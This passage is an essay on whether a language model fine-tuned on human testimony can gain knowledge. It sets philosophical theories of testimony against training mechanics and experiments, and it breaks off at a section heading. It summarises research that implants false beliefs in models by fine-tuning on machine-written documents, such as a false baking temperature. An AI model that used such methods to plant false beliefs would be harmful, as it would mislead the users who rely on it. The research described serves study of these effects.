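# Can a language model acquire knowledge through fine-tuning on human testimony?

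## What the question asks

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by picking likely continuations one after another. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, mostly written by people, and can then train it further on a smaller set of chosen texts, which is called fine-tuning. Much of the training text consists of people telling other people things, such as that a treaty ended a war or that a drug raises blood pressure. Philosophers call this testimony, and they broadly agree that a person can gain knowledge from it. Whether a model can gain knowledge through fine-tuning on testimony is harder to settle. A fine-tuned model will often give the right words when asked, but it could do so either because it has learned a fact or because it has learned to produce a string of words.

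### How a model learns from text

Under the surface a language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Numbers called weights fix how strongly each unit affects the next. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the process, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and an optimization procedure then shifts the weights so as to reduce a measure of error, the loss. For a stretch of text the loss is

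L = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the text. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token that it considered nearly impossible adds a great deal.

Take an invented country, Ardenia, and the statement "The capital of Ardenia is Velm". Let each word be one token, start counting at the second word, and use natural logarithms. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the sum comes out like this before and after training on the sentence:

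| Next word | Probability before | Adds to loss | Probability after | Adds to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ardenia | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Velm | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 21.64 | | 2.51 |

Nothing in this calculation refers to Ardenia itself. If the capital were a city called Dorn, the sentence would be false, but the figures in the table and the change to the weights would be the same. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) note in passing that the "correct" next word is the one that occurs in the text. The loss has no term for truth, so a model learns true and false sentences by the same rule.

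Truth can still affect what a model learns, because truthful texts tend to stay truthful and a model can use that pattern. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a simple case where a text makes two statements in a row, and either both are true or both are random. Suppose half the texts are truthful and there are 100 possible answers. A model that knows the facts but ignores which kind of text it is reading has an average loss of about 2.97 on the second answer, compared with about 2.30 if it could tell the two kinds apart. Minimising the loss can therefore lead a model to keep track of whether a text is truthful, but only because this helps it predict the next word.

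The pattern of the errors also matters. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions. When the errors followed a single false rule, the score at the same size was 48.8%. Models did favor the correct solutions over one false rule of a different design, but in general they did not filter out consistent errors.

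Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fitted to the distribution of entirely error-free text should still generate some false statements, which are called hallucinations when the model presents them as fact. These errors arise with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that the model cannot work out from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

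A model's training objective does not fully describe what the trained model can do. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring "all the model does is predict tokens" from "training minimized the error in predicting tokens", which they call the redescription fallacy. We therefore have to examine a model after training to find out whether it has learned a fact or only a sentence.

### Four ways of giving a model a statement

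A model can meet the sentence about Velm in several ways, and they differ in what changes inside it.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from websites, books and articles, often totaling trillions of words. The sentence about Velm might appear in that text once, a thousand times, or never. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

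Fine-tuning on documents uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller collection. A developer might train the model to predict every token in an encyclopedia article on Ardenia, or in several hundred articles. Of the ways to train a model, this is the most like giving someone a book.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses pairs of questions and answers, and the loss usually counts only the answer. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) writes this as a mask, with a factor of 1 for each token of the assistant's reply and 0 for each token from the user. For the question "What is the capital of Ardenia?" with the answer "Velm", only the probability of "Velm" enters the loss. The model still processes the question but is not trained to predict it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes the aim as teaching models "to mirror the expected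 responses". This is an odd position for a learner, since the model practises giving the answer without ever being told it.

The choice between documents and demonstrations has large effects. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, after the model's pretraining data ended. It then answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly. The same model learned a tone of voice, such as sarcastic or formal, from sample conversations so well that a judge matched 96.3% of its replies to the right tone. Those two experiments differ in several respects, so the researchers ran about 4,000 more to separate the factors. Question-and-answer pairs were among the most effective formats for teaching facts, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the least. Whether the facts concerned the outside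 world or the model's assigned character made little difference.

Finally, a user can put the article about Ardenia in the prompt with the question. The model then has the statement in context. It reads the text while answering, but its weights don't change, so without the article it answers as it did before. (In retrieval augmentation, software looks up such texts when a question arrives.) The difference between having a statement in context and having it in the weights matters most when the world changes. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that once training has ended, a new fact can affect the model's output only if someone supplies it. If Ardenia moved its capital to Dorn tomorrow, a model with the old statement in its weights would keep answering "Velm" until somebody retrained it or showed it the news.

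### The model as hearer and as speaker

In philosophy, testimony happens whenever one person tells something to someone else, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. Here, the term covers any spoken or written statement by which someone tells others that something is so, and "hearer" means anyone who receives the statement, including a reader. A gazetteer entry on Ardenia and a remark in a travel blog are both testimony.

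Most philosophical writing on AI and testimony has been about cases where the model talks and a person listens. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, reviews why standard theories deny that a chatbot can testify. On these theories, a chatbot doesn't intend to inform anyone, can't be held responsible for what it asserts, and isn't the sort of thing that can betray a person's trust. These are reasons to doubt that a model is a proper speaker, but they leave open whether it can learn from human speakers. Small children, for example, learn a great deal from what they are told, even though they are poor witnesses.

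Reynolds, however, thinks a model is not a hearer, at least in the ordinary sense. On his view, a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony but stands outside the exchange, in which a hearer trusts a speaker under shared norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out a relevant distinction, drawn by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, between speaker testimony and hearer testimony. Speaker testimony requires that the speaker reasonably intend to convey some information, and hearer testimony requires that a hearer reasonably take the speaker's act as conveying it. The geographer who wrote the gazetteer entry meant to inform her readers, so her entry is speaker testimony whatever a developer later does with it. Whether it is also hearer testimony for a model depends on whether the model can take a text as conveying information.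 That is a large part of what is in dispute, so calling the model a hearer should not be read as settling the question.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a hearer must have positive reasons to trust the speaker or must merely have no undefeated reasons for doubt. Any answer for models will depend partly on that dispute.

### Five tests

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on the statement about Ardenia. One could check the result in five ways, listed roughly in order of how demanding they are.

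1. Repetition. Someone types "The capital of Ardenia is" and the model continues with "Velm".
2. Rewording. The model also gives "Velm" when the request takes another form, such as "Which city is Ardenia's capital?" or a form with the blank entry "Capital of Ardenia:".
3. Combination. Asked where a French diplomat at the embassy in Ardenia probably lives, the model puts the statement together with the fact that embassies usually stand in capitals, and answers "Velm".
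4. Challenge. A user insists that the capital is Dorn, or tells the model to reconsider from first principles, and the model keeps to "Velm".
5. Source. The model accepts the statement because it came from a reliable gazetteer, and would not have accepted it from a website known for hoaxes.

A model that passes the repetition test and fails the others has learned the surface form of the statement and nothing more.

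A model can learn to complete a sentence correctly and still fail when the prompt is reworded. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on invented pairs of countries and capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". It produced the right capital 99.5% of the time after the trained wording and never after a list entry of the form "- Capital of X:". They first trained a second model on five ways of phrasing such facts about other countries, then gave it exactly the same training on the invented pairs. It succeeded on the list entry 97.7% of the time. The first model's failure is therefore ambiguous, because it may have learned the facts but lacked a way to retrieve them.

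The tests of combination and challenge correspond to work by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). In *Believe It or Not*, they try to separate belief from "mere parroting" by measuring belief depth, meaning how far a claim put into a model by training or other means behaves like the model's ordinary knowledge. One of their false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the actual 350°F. To test combination, they asked models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, tasks in which the claim matters but isn't mentioned. To test challenge, they told models that their recent training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. They also examined the models' internal states, whereas the five tests cover only behaviour.

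The order of the tests is only rough. One of Slocum and colleagues' models, trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it. Standing firm is also not always right. A sensible hearer who believes that Velm is the capital of Ardenia should drop that belief after reading a new constitution that names Dorn, so a fair challenge has to apply pressure without supplying good evidence.

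The source test differs in kind from the others. A model could pass all the others with a false claim it learned from a liar, and it would then hold the claim firmly but not know it. Even when the claim is true, the model seems to have acquired it by luck if it would have absorbed the opposite just as readily from the hoax site. Some accounts of testimony require less of a hearer, which is one reason to keep this test separate. It is also harder to run, because questioning one model can't show what it would have accepted from someone else. An experimenter has to train models on the same statement from different sources and compare them.

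### Why many experiments use invented or machine-written statements

If a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, nobody can tell which of its many pretraining texts it learned this from. To find out what fine-tuning did, an experimenter needs a statement the model could not already have learned. Jang and colleagues therefore made up their countries, and Zhao and colleagues used fictional entities and events later than the model's pretraining data. False statements about real things serve a similar purpose. If a model starts recommending 450°F for cakes after fine-tuning, the recommendation almost certainly came from the experiment.

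No library holds thousands of documents that take a false baking temperature for granted, so Slocum and colleagues had a model write them. It listed document types, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each type, then wrote full drafts and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The variety was important because training on paraphrases of the same material generalized less well.

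A machine-written article about cakes is not, strictly speaking, human testimony, because no one is telling anyone anything in it. The training loss depends on the tokens and not on who produced them, which gives some reason to think that this matters little for learning. However, the texts themselves are likely to differ. People contradict one another, hedge, misremember and repeat rumours, whereas documents generated to support one claim all agree. Krestnikov's results suggest that this consistency is what allows a model to learn a falsehood, so experiments with generated documents may make training on testimony look more effective at instilling a claim than it would be with a disorderly human record.

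## What a hearer needs in order to learn from testimony

Philosophers disagree about what a hearer must contribute to learn from testimony. They usually call what a true belief needs to count as knowledge "justification". Someone who correctly guesses that Velm is the capital of Ardenia has a true belief without justification, but someone who reads it in a good gazetteer seems to have both. Theories of testimony try to explain why. These theories concern human hearers, who plainly have beliefs. We will assume for now that a language model can have beliefs too, so that we can ask whether it meets the other conditions.

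### Reasons to trust the speaker

David Hume held that we believe witnesses because experience has shown us that they are usually right. He wrote that our confidence comes from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces learning from testimony to perception, memory and inference. For example, a hearer perceives that a friend said the shop is open, remembers that the friend has been right about such things before, and infers that the shop is open.

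The more exact condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not rest ultimately on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a reason to doubt a statement or its source, such as the news that the speaker was drunk. Further information can defeat it, such as the news that he was reading aloud from a timetable.

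Some reductionists have held that a hearer needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady raised two objections to this requirement. The first is that checking testimony against other testimony is circular. To check what Alice said, a hearer might ask Bill, and to check Bill she might ask Carly, but to check Carly she must go back to Alice or find a fourth person. The second is that nobody has time to confirm for themselves more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology.

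In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) concedes that nobody can establish that testimony is generally reliable without relying on testimony, but she thinks nobody needs to. On her view, called local reductionism, a hearer needs evidence only that the particular speaker is trustworthy about the particular statement. A hearer can therefore reasonably believe a notoriously inaccurate speaker about what he ate for breakfast, and doubt a careful speaker on a subject that upsets her.

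Fricker takes some trouble over what "trustworthy" means here. Suppose it meant "either the gazetteer doesn't say that Velm is the capital, or Velm is the capital". Anyone who already knew the capital would then know that the gazetteer was trustworthy on the point, without knowing anything about the gazetteer. Her first approximation is therefore a claim about what would happen:

If S were to assert that P on this occasion, then it would be the case that P.

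To know that a gazetteer is reliable, a reader usually has to know something about the book itself, such as who compiled it or how accurate it is about other countries. An experimenter can look for similar knowledge in a model by testing whether it has learned anything about the source of a statement as well as the statement itself.

The standard objection to every form of reductionism is based on young children. A three-year-old learns a great deal from her parents but hasn't lived long enough to check their track record. If she gains knowledge this way, positive reasons can't be necessary. A traveler who asks a stranger the way to a hotel also seems to gain knowledge without positive reasons, although some reductionists reply that the setting itself gives the traveler evidence.

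The child can go and look at the puppy her father mentioned, but a model trained only on text can check the gazetteer only against more text, except for things it can work out itself, such as whether a column of population figures adds up. If its reasons for trusting testimony must not ultimately rest on testimony, it can know almost nothing by fine-tuning. Fricker's requirement is weaker. She asks for non-circular evidence about a speaker, meaning evidence that does not depend on that speaker's testimony, and she accepts that testimony helped form the hearer's background beliefs. A model could meet this requirement if many independent texts agreed with the gazetteer and the model had come to rely on it for that reason.

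However, Fricker also excludes what she calls the "barometer" approach from learning from testimony. In this approach, someone finds correlations between the noises that creatures make and the state of the world, without regarding the creatures as agents or the noises as meaningful acts. Jennifer Lackey makes a related distinction in *Testimonial knowledge*. If a woman sings "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice, a listener who believes this purely from the sound of her voice has learned it by hearing and not from testimony, because the belief isn't based on the content of her words.

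Fine-tuning certainly teaches models things that the training text shows but does not state. A model trained on gazetteers may learn that they use short sentences, though no gazetteer states this. When the model learns from a sentence that Velm is the capital, the sentence's content does seem to matter. It is much less clear that the model treats the sentence as a person's assertion. If it does not, Fricker would compare its learning to reading a barometer rather than to learning from testimony.

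### A right to believe without reasons

Thomas Reid argued in the 1760s that nature disposes us to believe what people tell us. His evidence was that trust is strongest in infancy and experience later restrains it, whereas trust that came from experience would start weak and grow. Non-reductionists hold that hearers are entitled to follow this disposition without positive reasons to trust a speaker, as long as they have no unanswered reason for doubt (an "undefeated defeater").

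Modern non-reductionists usually ground this right in facts about the rationality of speakers and about what understanding involves, according to Faulkner (2012) in *Précis of “Knowledge on Trust”*. Tyler Burge, for example, holds that a person may accept anything that is presented as true and that he finds intelligible, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Burge's reason is that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and what a rational source presents as true deserves to be presumed true. Coady appealed instead to the conditions for understanding a language. If a community's reports bore no relation to the facts, an outsider could never work out what they meant, so the fact that we understand one another is some evidence that many reports are true.

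Burge calls the right an entitlement. Herbert (2025) explains in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* that an entitlement supports a belief even if the believer can't state or understand the entitlement. A model would therefore not have to explain why it trusts gazetteers. It would still have to understand the statement, so the entitlement would not extend to a model that can only complete the sentence it was trained on.

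Fricker criticizes such a right as "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". It seems irresponsible, for example, to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website merely because one has no particular reason to doubt him. In one of Lackey's cases, aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but she also has no idea whether the marks mean what they would mean in English, or whether the aliens were joking. Lackey concludes that the finder needs some positive reason before she believes the report, while some non-reductionists would let her believe it without one.

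Sanford Goldberg's example of Polyanna, retold by Herbert, shows what is wrong with gullibility. Polyanna never considers that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. She believes what a speaker named Erika tells her, and there happens to be no reason to doubt it, but she would have believed Erika even if there had been excellent reasons for doubt. Goldberg and Henderson (2006), in *Monitoring and anti-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, reply to Fricker that a non-reductionist can deny that Polyanna is justified. On their view, hearers need no positive reasons, but they must be sensitive to defeaters, meaning that they would notice and respond to signs of unreliability if there were any. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remaining dispute may be largely about whether so demanding a view should still be called "anti-reductionism".

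Fricker and her non-reductionist critics both require the hearer to be sensitive to defeaters, although Burge, on Herbert's reading, does not. Hearers can show this sensitivity by noticing signs in the speaker, such as fidgeting, or by checking what they hear against what they already believe. Goldberg thinks people do this checking constantly and without awareness. A model can't watch the writer, so the check against existing beliefs is the more promising place to look for sensitivity in training.

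### What a weight update does with a surprising statement

The basic training calculation has no such check, and a surprising statement changes the model more than an expected one. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, then converts these scores into probabilities. If it gave probability p to the token that comes next, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it.

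Suppose a model has learned from good sources that the capital of Ardenia is Dorn. After the words "The capital of Ardenia is", it gives Dorn a probability of 0.95 and Velm 0.001. A developer then fine-tunes it on a page from a hoax site that names Velm as the capital. Training pushes the model toward Velm with a strength of 0.999 and away from Dorn with a strength of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. If the model had already given Velm a probability of 0.9, the push toward Velm would have been only 0.1. The push is largest when the new text contradicts what the model had learned, which is when a careful hearer would question the source.

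The model may be less like Polyanna than this suggests, because its probabilities depend on all the preceding text, which might include the hoax site's name. Training could therefore teach the model that this site writes "Velm" without changing its answer of "Dorn" elsewhere. If so, the sensitivity would show up in what the model learned, even though no step of the training rejected anything. We can't work out how far this happens from the arithmetic alone, because the scores come from weights that the model also uses for other texts.

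A developer could also do the checking by leaving hoax sites out of the training data, much as parents choose a small child's books. It is debatable whether this satisfies the condition, since Fricker and Goldberg both require sensitivity in the hearer, and the model would have believed a hoax site if the developer had included it.

Herbert argues that the condition may be unnecessary, at least for reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who draws a marble with her eyes shut from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue ones will usually get a red one. In the same way, if most speakers tell the truth, a hearer who believes everything will mostly believe truths. Human monitoring doesn't seem to add much. Herbert cites a review of 384 research samples in which people distinguished lies from truths at rates within a few points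 of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. He also discusses a more generous estimate of 57%.

We can put numbers on this. Let b be the share of statements that are true, t the share of true statements that a hearer accepts, and f the share of false ones. Among the statements the hearer accepts, the share that are true is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

One way for a hearer to reach 57% accuracy on an equal mix of truths and lies is to accept 64% of the truths and 50% of the lies. If 90% of statements are true, monitoring at these rates raises the share of truths among accepted statements from 90% to 92%, but the hearer rejects 36% of the truths. If only half are true, monitoring raises the share from 50% to 56%.

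Herbert's argument would apply well to a model fine-tuned on a carefully edited encyclopedia, but less well to one fine-tuned on a random collection of web pages. He expects speakers to be honest because liars face shame, resentment and the loss of their reputation, and these pressures have little effect on anonymous writers or automatic spam generators. Honest people also repeat mistakes, so the share of statements that are true may be lower than the share that are honest.

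### Hybrid views

Several philosophers have tried to keep what is plausible on each side. In later work, Fricker proposed that adults need positive reasons to accept testimony, while children in the developmental phase do not. Pretraining could be compared to childhood. By the time a developer fine-tunes a model on Ardenian gazetteers, it has processed more text than any person could read, including a good deal about which kinds of publication make mistakes. If models have an adulthood, fine-tuning falls within it, and Fricker's proposal would then require the model to have positive reasons for accepting the gazetteers' claims.

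On Lackey's view, the speaker must be a reliable reporter, and the hearer needs only enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational. The finder of the alien notebook has no such reason and so fails this standard, but Lackey hopes that young children can meet it. It seems the most practical of these standards to apply to a model. One would check the gazetteer's accuracy by ordinary means, then test whether the model distinguishes at all between decent and worthless sources. A model that would learn equally from both would fail, even if its developer had happened to give it only good books.

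The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hearer who gets one traffic report from Rebecca, who is reliable, and another from Umar, who is not. She has no reason to prefer either. If only the speakers' reliability counted, she would be justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, even though the two reports look alike to her. Some philosophers find this result absurd. A fine-tuned model will often be in her position, since a page of text may not show how carefully it was prepared.

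### Whether the speaker must know

Philosophers also disagree about where the hearer's knowledge comes from. According to the transmission view, testimony can only pass on knowledge that the speaker already has. Its defenders usually compare testimony to memory, since nobody can remember today something she never knew before. They often add that if the speaker knows something and the hearer believes it on her word without an undefeated defeater, the hearer knows it too.

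Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the relevant textbooks but does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She teaches her fourth-grade class that it did, and the children believe her. Stella doesn't know this herself because she doesn't believe it, but Lackey argues that the children can come to know it. If Lackey is right, testimony can create knowledge that the speaker lacks.

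Defenders of transmission can reply that the knowledge came from the biologists behind the textbooks and that Stella only passed it on, like a librarian handing over a book she thinks is nonsense. This reply no longer requires the speaker to know, but it still requires that somebody earlier in the chain did. Defenders can also deny that the children know. Robert Audi holds that testimony can create justification but can only transmit knowledge, not create it, which would allow the children a reasonable belief that falls short of knowledge. The first reply seems better, because we ordinarily think that children learn biology at school, and we don't first check whether their teacher believes it.

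Lackey gives another case, in which no textbook could be the source of any knowledge the hearer gains. An eye doctor tells Persia, wrongly, that some drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. Persia ignores him, sees a badger in the parking lot, and later tells her friend Fred. The warning is a defeater for Persia, so she doesn't know that there was a badger. Nobody before her knew it either. Fred hasn't heard about the warning and has good reason to trust Persia, and Lackey says he knows that there was a badger. This case is less convincing than Stella's, because Persia would have ignored the warning even if it had been correct, and Fred was lucky that it wasn't.

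Much training text comes from anonymous writers, and some from writers who didn't care whether it was true. Suppose a copywriter copies the claim that Velm is the capital into a travel article without thinking about it. If the speaker must know the claim is true, a model can't gain that knowledge from the article. If someone earlier in the chain must know, the answer depends on where the copywriter found the claim. If Lackey is right, it depends on how reliable such articles are, whatever the copywriter believed. Her view suits a large collection of text best, because researchers can check a sample of statements for accuracy but can't interview thousands of writers they can't identify.

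Insincere authors raise a harder problem. In two cases from Goldberg, Wilma's reliable friend Fred tells her that Barney has been at a stonecutters' conference all day. Fred knows this in the first case, but in the second he made it up and it happens to be true. Wilma reasons the same way in both cases, yet she seems to know where Barney was only when Fred is honest.

A developer could train two identical copies of a model on word-for-word identical gazetteer entries, one written by a geographer who checked it and the other by a hoaxer who got it right by accident. If everything else about the training is the same, the two copies end up with the same weights. Yet on Goldberg's account, only the first could know that Velm is the capital. No test of the models would reveal this difference, so experiments on a model's answers can never provide all the evidence about what it knows.

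Another complication is that a model may acquire a claim that no one person supplied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a United Nations Population Commission report on the populations of many regions, for which each member researched one part. So no member believed a combined claim about North, Central and South America before reading the report, yet readers could learn that claim from it. Someone who holds the transmission view may say that the commission knew it as a group. Group knowledge isn't needed to explain how a model combines statements from several authors, since the model could get each statement by transmission and infer the combined claim.

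Lackey also disputes the second claim, that a hearer gains knowledge if the speaker knows and the hearer has no reason to doubt. In her example, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin tells him, truthfully, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes it, and would have believed it despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey denies that Quinn knows Kevin is moving. A model that absorbs any statement in its fine-tuning text would be in Quinn's position even if experts wrote the text, so choosing excellent sources does not by itself satisfy the requirement that a hearer be sensitive to contrary evidence.

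### Whether anyone told the model anything

All these theories treat a statement as something a hearer can pick up and assess. Defenders of the assurance view think this leaves out the relationship between speaker and hearer. They start from J. L. Austin's comparison between telling and promising. Someone who promises something gives the other person a right to rely on it, and Austin thought someone who says "I know" does much the same.

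Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that a speaker who openly tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. Petroff's *Understanding that We're Getting Told* recounts Moran's example of a photographer who finds that one of his pictures shows a corpse in a park. The photograph is evidence of a death whatever he intended when he took it. A sketch of the corpse would give his friends a reason to believe him only because of what he believed and intended. Moran adds that evidence usually loses its value when someone plants it on purpose, as with a fingerprint left for the police to find, but a statement can be deliberate without losing its value.

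Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation. If a woman tells a man that it is noon and he gives her word no weight at all, he slights her, unless his doubt is really about something else, such as her watch. A bystander who ignores the same remark slights nobody. Hinchman's definition, for sincere cases, is roughly this:

A speaker tells a hearer something if and only if the hearer recognizes that the speaker, in asserting it, intends this very recognition to give the hearer a reason to believe it.

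The reason is provisional, since defeaters can cancel it, and A acquires it only by trusting S. In Hinchman's sense of trust, A can trust S without evidence that she is trustworthy, as long as A would withdraw that trust on finding evidence that she isn't. Trust in this sense gives no justification if S is unworthy of it. If S can't back up what she said, A has a complaint against her that an overhearer does not have. The overhearer must instead reason from evidence of S's reliability to the truth of what she said.

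By this standard a model seems to overhear most of its training text. The geographer who compiled the gazetteer, for example, was writing for people. However, a writer can tell something to an audience without having each member in mind, as with Hinchman's example of a journal's readers. Hinchman also imagines a host who posts party invitations on his own block, where strangers from nearby blocks see them and suppose that they are invited. It is hard to say whether the strangers are invited, and similarly hard to say whether a public web page addresses a model trained on it. The model has a much weaker claim to be addressed by private letters, or by forum replies that answer one person's question. Documents that a developer writes to train a model come closest to addressing it.

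Even being addressed directly would not be enough, because the hearer must also recognize the speaker's intention. The training loss does not require a model to represent intentions. A model may represent them anyway, since a writer's purpose helps to predict her next word, but we would need evidence from the trained model. This makes Reynolds's claim that a model stands outside the exchange more precise, because a model might learn from the gazetteer's sentence without accepting an invitation to trust the geographer.

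How much a model loses by this depends on whether assurances justify beliefs, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Lackey imagines that a friend tells you the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn eavesdrops. Evelyn knows as much about the friend as you do and judges testimony just as well. The friend gave the assurance only to you, but it is hard to see how your belief is any better supported than hers. Reviewing Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Peter Graham makes the related point that if "evidence" just means a reason to think something true, as many philosophers use the word, then an assurance is evidence too, though of a distinctive kind.

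Hinchman's recognition requirement may also be too demanding for people. To recognize that a speaker intends you to gain a reason by recognizing her intention, you have to think about what she thinks about your thoughts. Research in developmental psychology suggests that most children can't do this until they are about five or six, but they learn from their parents long before then. Petroff objects that hearers need evidence even to tell what kind of speech act they are hearing. When someone walks in covered with snow and calls it a beautiful day, we can tell from the weather outside that she is joking.

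The objection based on Evelyn, the eavesdropper, seems decisive for the question about models. If she can know that the shop is open, then being an eavesdropper does not stop a model from knowing things either. If assurance theorists are right that she needs evidence where you, the person addressed, do not, then the model needs evidence too and must meet the reductionists' demand for reasons to trust the source.

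### What one would have to observe

Each theory suggests something to look for, though some of it lies outside the model.

| Theory | Condition on the hearer | What would show a model meeting or failing it |
|---|---|---|
| Local reductionism | Has evidence, independent of the source's own word, that the source is trustworthy here | It adopts a statement from a source whose other claims matched independent texts, and not from one whose claims did not. It fails if it adopts both alike. |
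| Non-reductionism without monitoring | Understands the statement and has no undefeated defeater | It uses the statement correctly in new settings, and nothing it had learned counted strongly against it. It fails if it can only repeat the sentence. |
| Non-reductionism with sensitivity | Would have withheld belief if there had been defeaters | A copy trained with a credible warning about the source does not adopt the statement. It fails if the warning makes no difference. |
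| Lackey's hybrid view | Has modest reasons to trust a source that is in fact reliable | It discounts plainly worthless sources, and a separate check shows that this source is accurate. It fails if either part is missing. |
| Reliabilism | Forms beliefs by a process that mostly yields truths | Most of what it adopts from a realistic mixture of texts is true. It fails if much of it is false. |
| Transmission view | Gets the statement from someone who knew it, and has no undefeated defeater | The text's history leads back to someone who knew. It fails if nobody did, whatever the model answers. |
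| Assurance view | Recognizes the writer's invitation to trust and accepts it | It treats a statement made to readers differently from the same words in a novel or a joke. It fails if it treats them alike. Success would be only partial evidence, since the text must also address it. |

We can establish by philosophical argument that Polyanna is a poor hearer, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular model resembles her. These would test whether a warning about the source changes what the model learns, and the results could easily differ between models and between training methods. They wouldn't settle which theory of knowledge is right, however. A model that believed everything in a very accurate encyclopedia might know a great deal by Herbert's reliabilist standard and nothing by Goldberg's, even if the two philosophers agreed on every measurement. Both would also be assuming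 that the model has beliefs.

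## Whether a language model can believe or know anything

Most philosophers hold that knowledge requires truth, belief and justification. From here on, suppose that Ardenia is a real country whose capital is Velm, and that a model answers that Velm is the capital of Ardenia. It is easy to say whether the answer is true, because that depends only on Ardenia. It is harder to say whether the model believes anything, whether its words are about Ardenia at all, and what more it would need to know this.

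### Five definitions of knowledge

Researchers often say that a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing word of a sentence. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared this usage with definitions from philosophy and found gaps and inconsistencies. They interpreted five philosophical definitions for language models, and each suggests a different test for the model trained on Ardenia.

1. Knowledge is true belief. Crispin Sartwell defended this view, on which a guess doesn't count because the guesser isn't committed to the answer. The model should give "Velm" with confidence and also accept what follows from it, such as that Dorn is not the capital.
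2. Knowledge is justified true belief. This is the traditional definition. One would ask the model for its reasons, or trace its answer back to the training text that supports it.
3. Knowledge is a basic mental state. Timothy Williamson argues that we can't break it down into belief plus other ingredients. One would look inside the model for a state that it has when it knows something and lacks when it merely has a good guess.
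4. Knowledge is true belief that arises from intellectual virtue, such as carefulness or open-mindedness. This is Linda Zagzebski's view. One would examine how the model came to answer "Velm", and whether it did anything that deserves credit, such as giving more weight to careful sources.
5. Knowledge is being able to get things right in the situations that call for it. This definition draws on J. L. Austin. One would give the model tasks that depend on the capital, such as addressing a letter to the French embassy.

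One model can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose it learned the capital of Velm from a hoaxer who happened to be right. It could still be confident, consistent and useful. It would then know the capital if knowledge is true belief or the ability to get things right, but not if knowledge requires good grounds or intellectual virtue. Two researchers may therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it "knows" something.

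Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists, asking which definitions they preferred and whether language models can really be said to know things, and compared the two professions. Such a survey can show what experts mean by a word, and a large difference between the professions would suggest that they are likely to misunderstand each other. It is much weaker evidence about the models, because respondents can give the same answer for different reasons. One might deny that models know things because she thinks only conscious beings have beliefs, and another because he has seen a chatbot invent a court case. New evidence about accuracy should change his mind but not hers. The survey also dates from 2024, when GPT-4 was a leading model.

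### What it would take to have a belief

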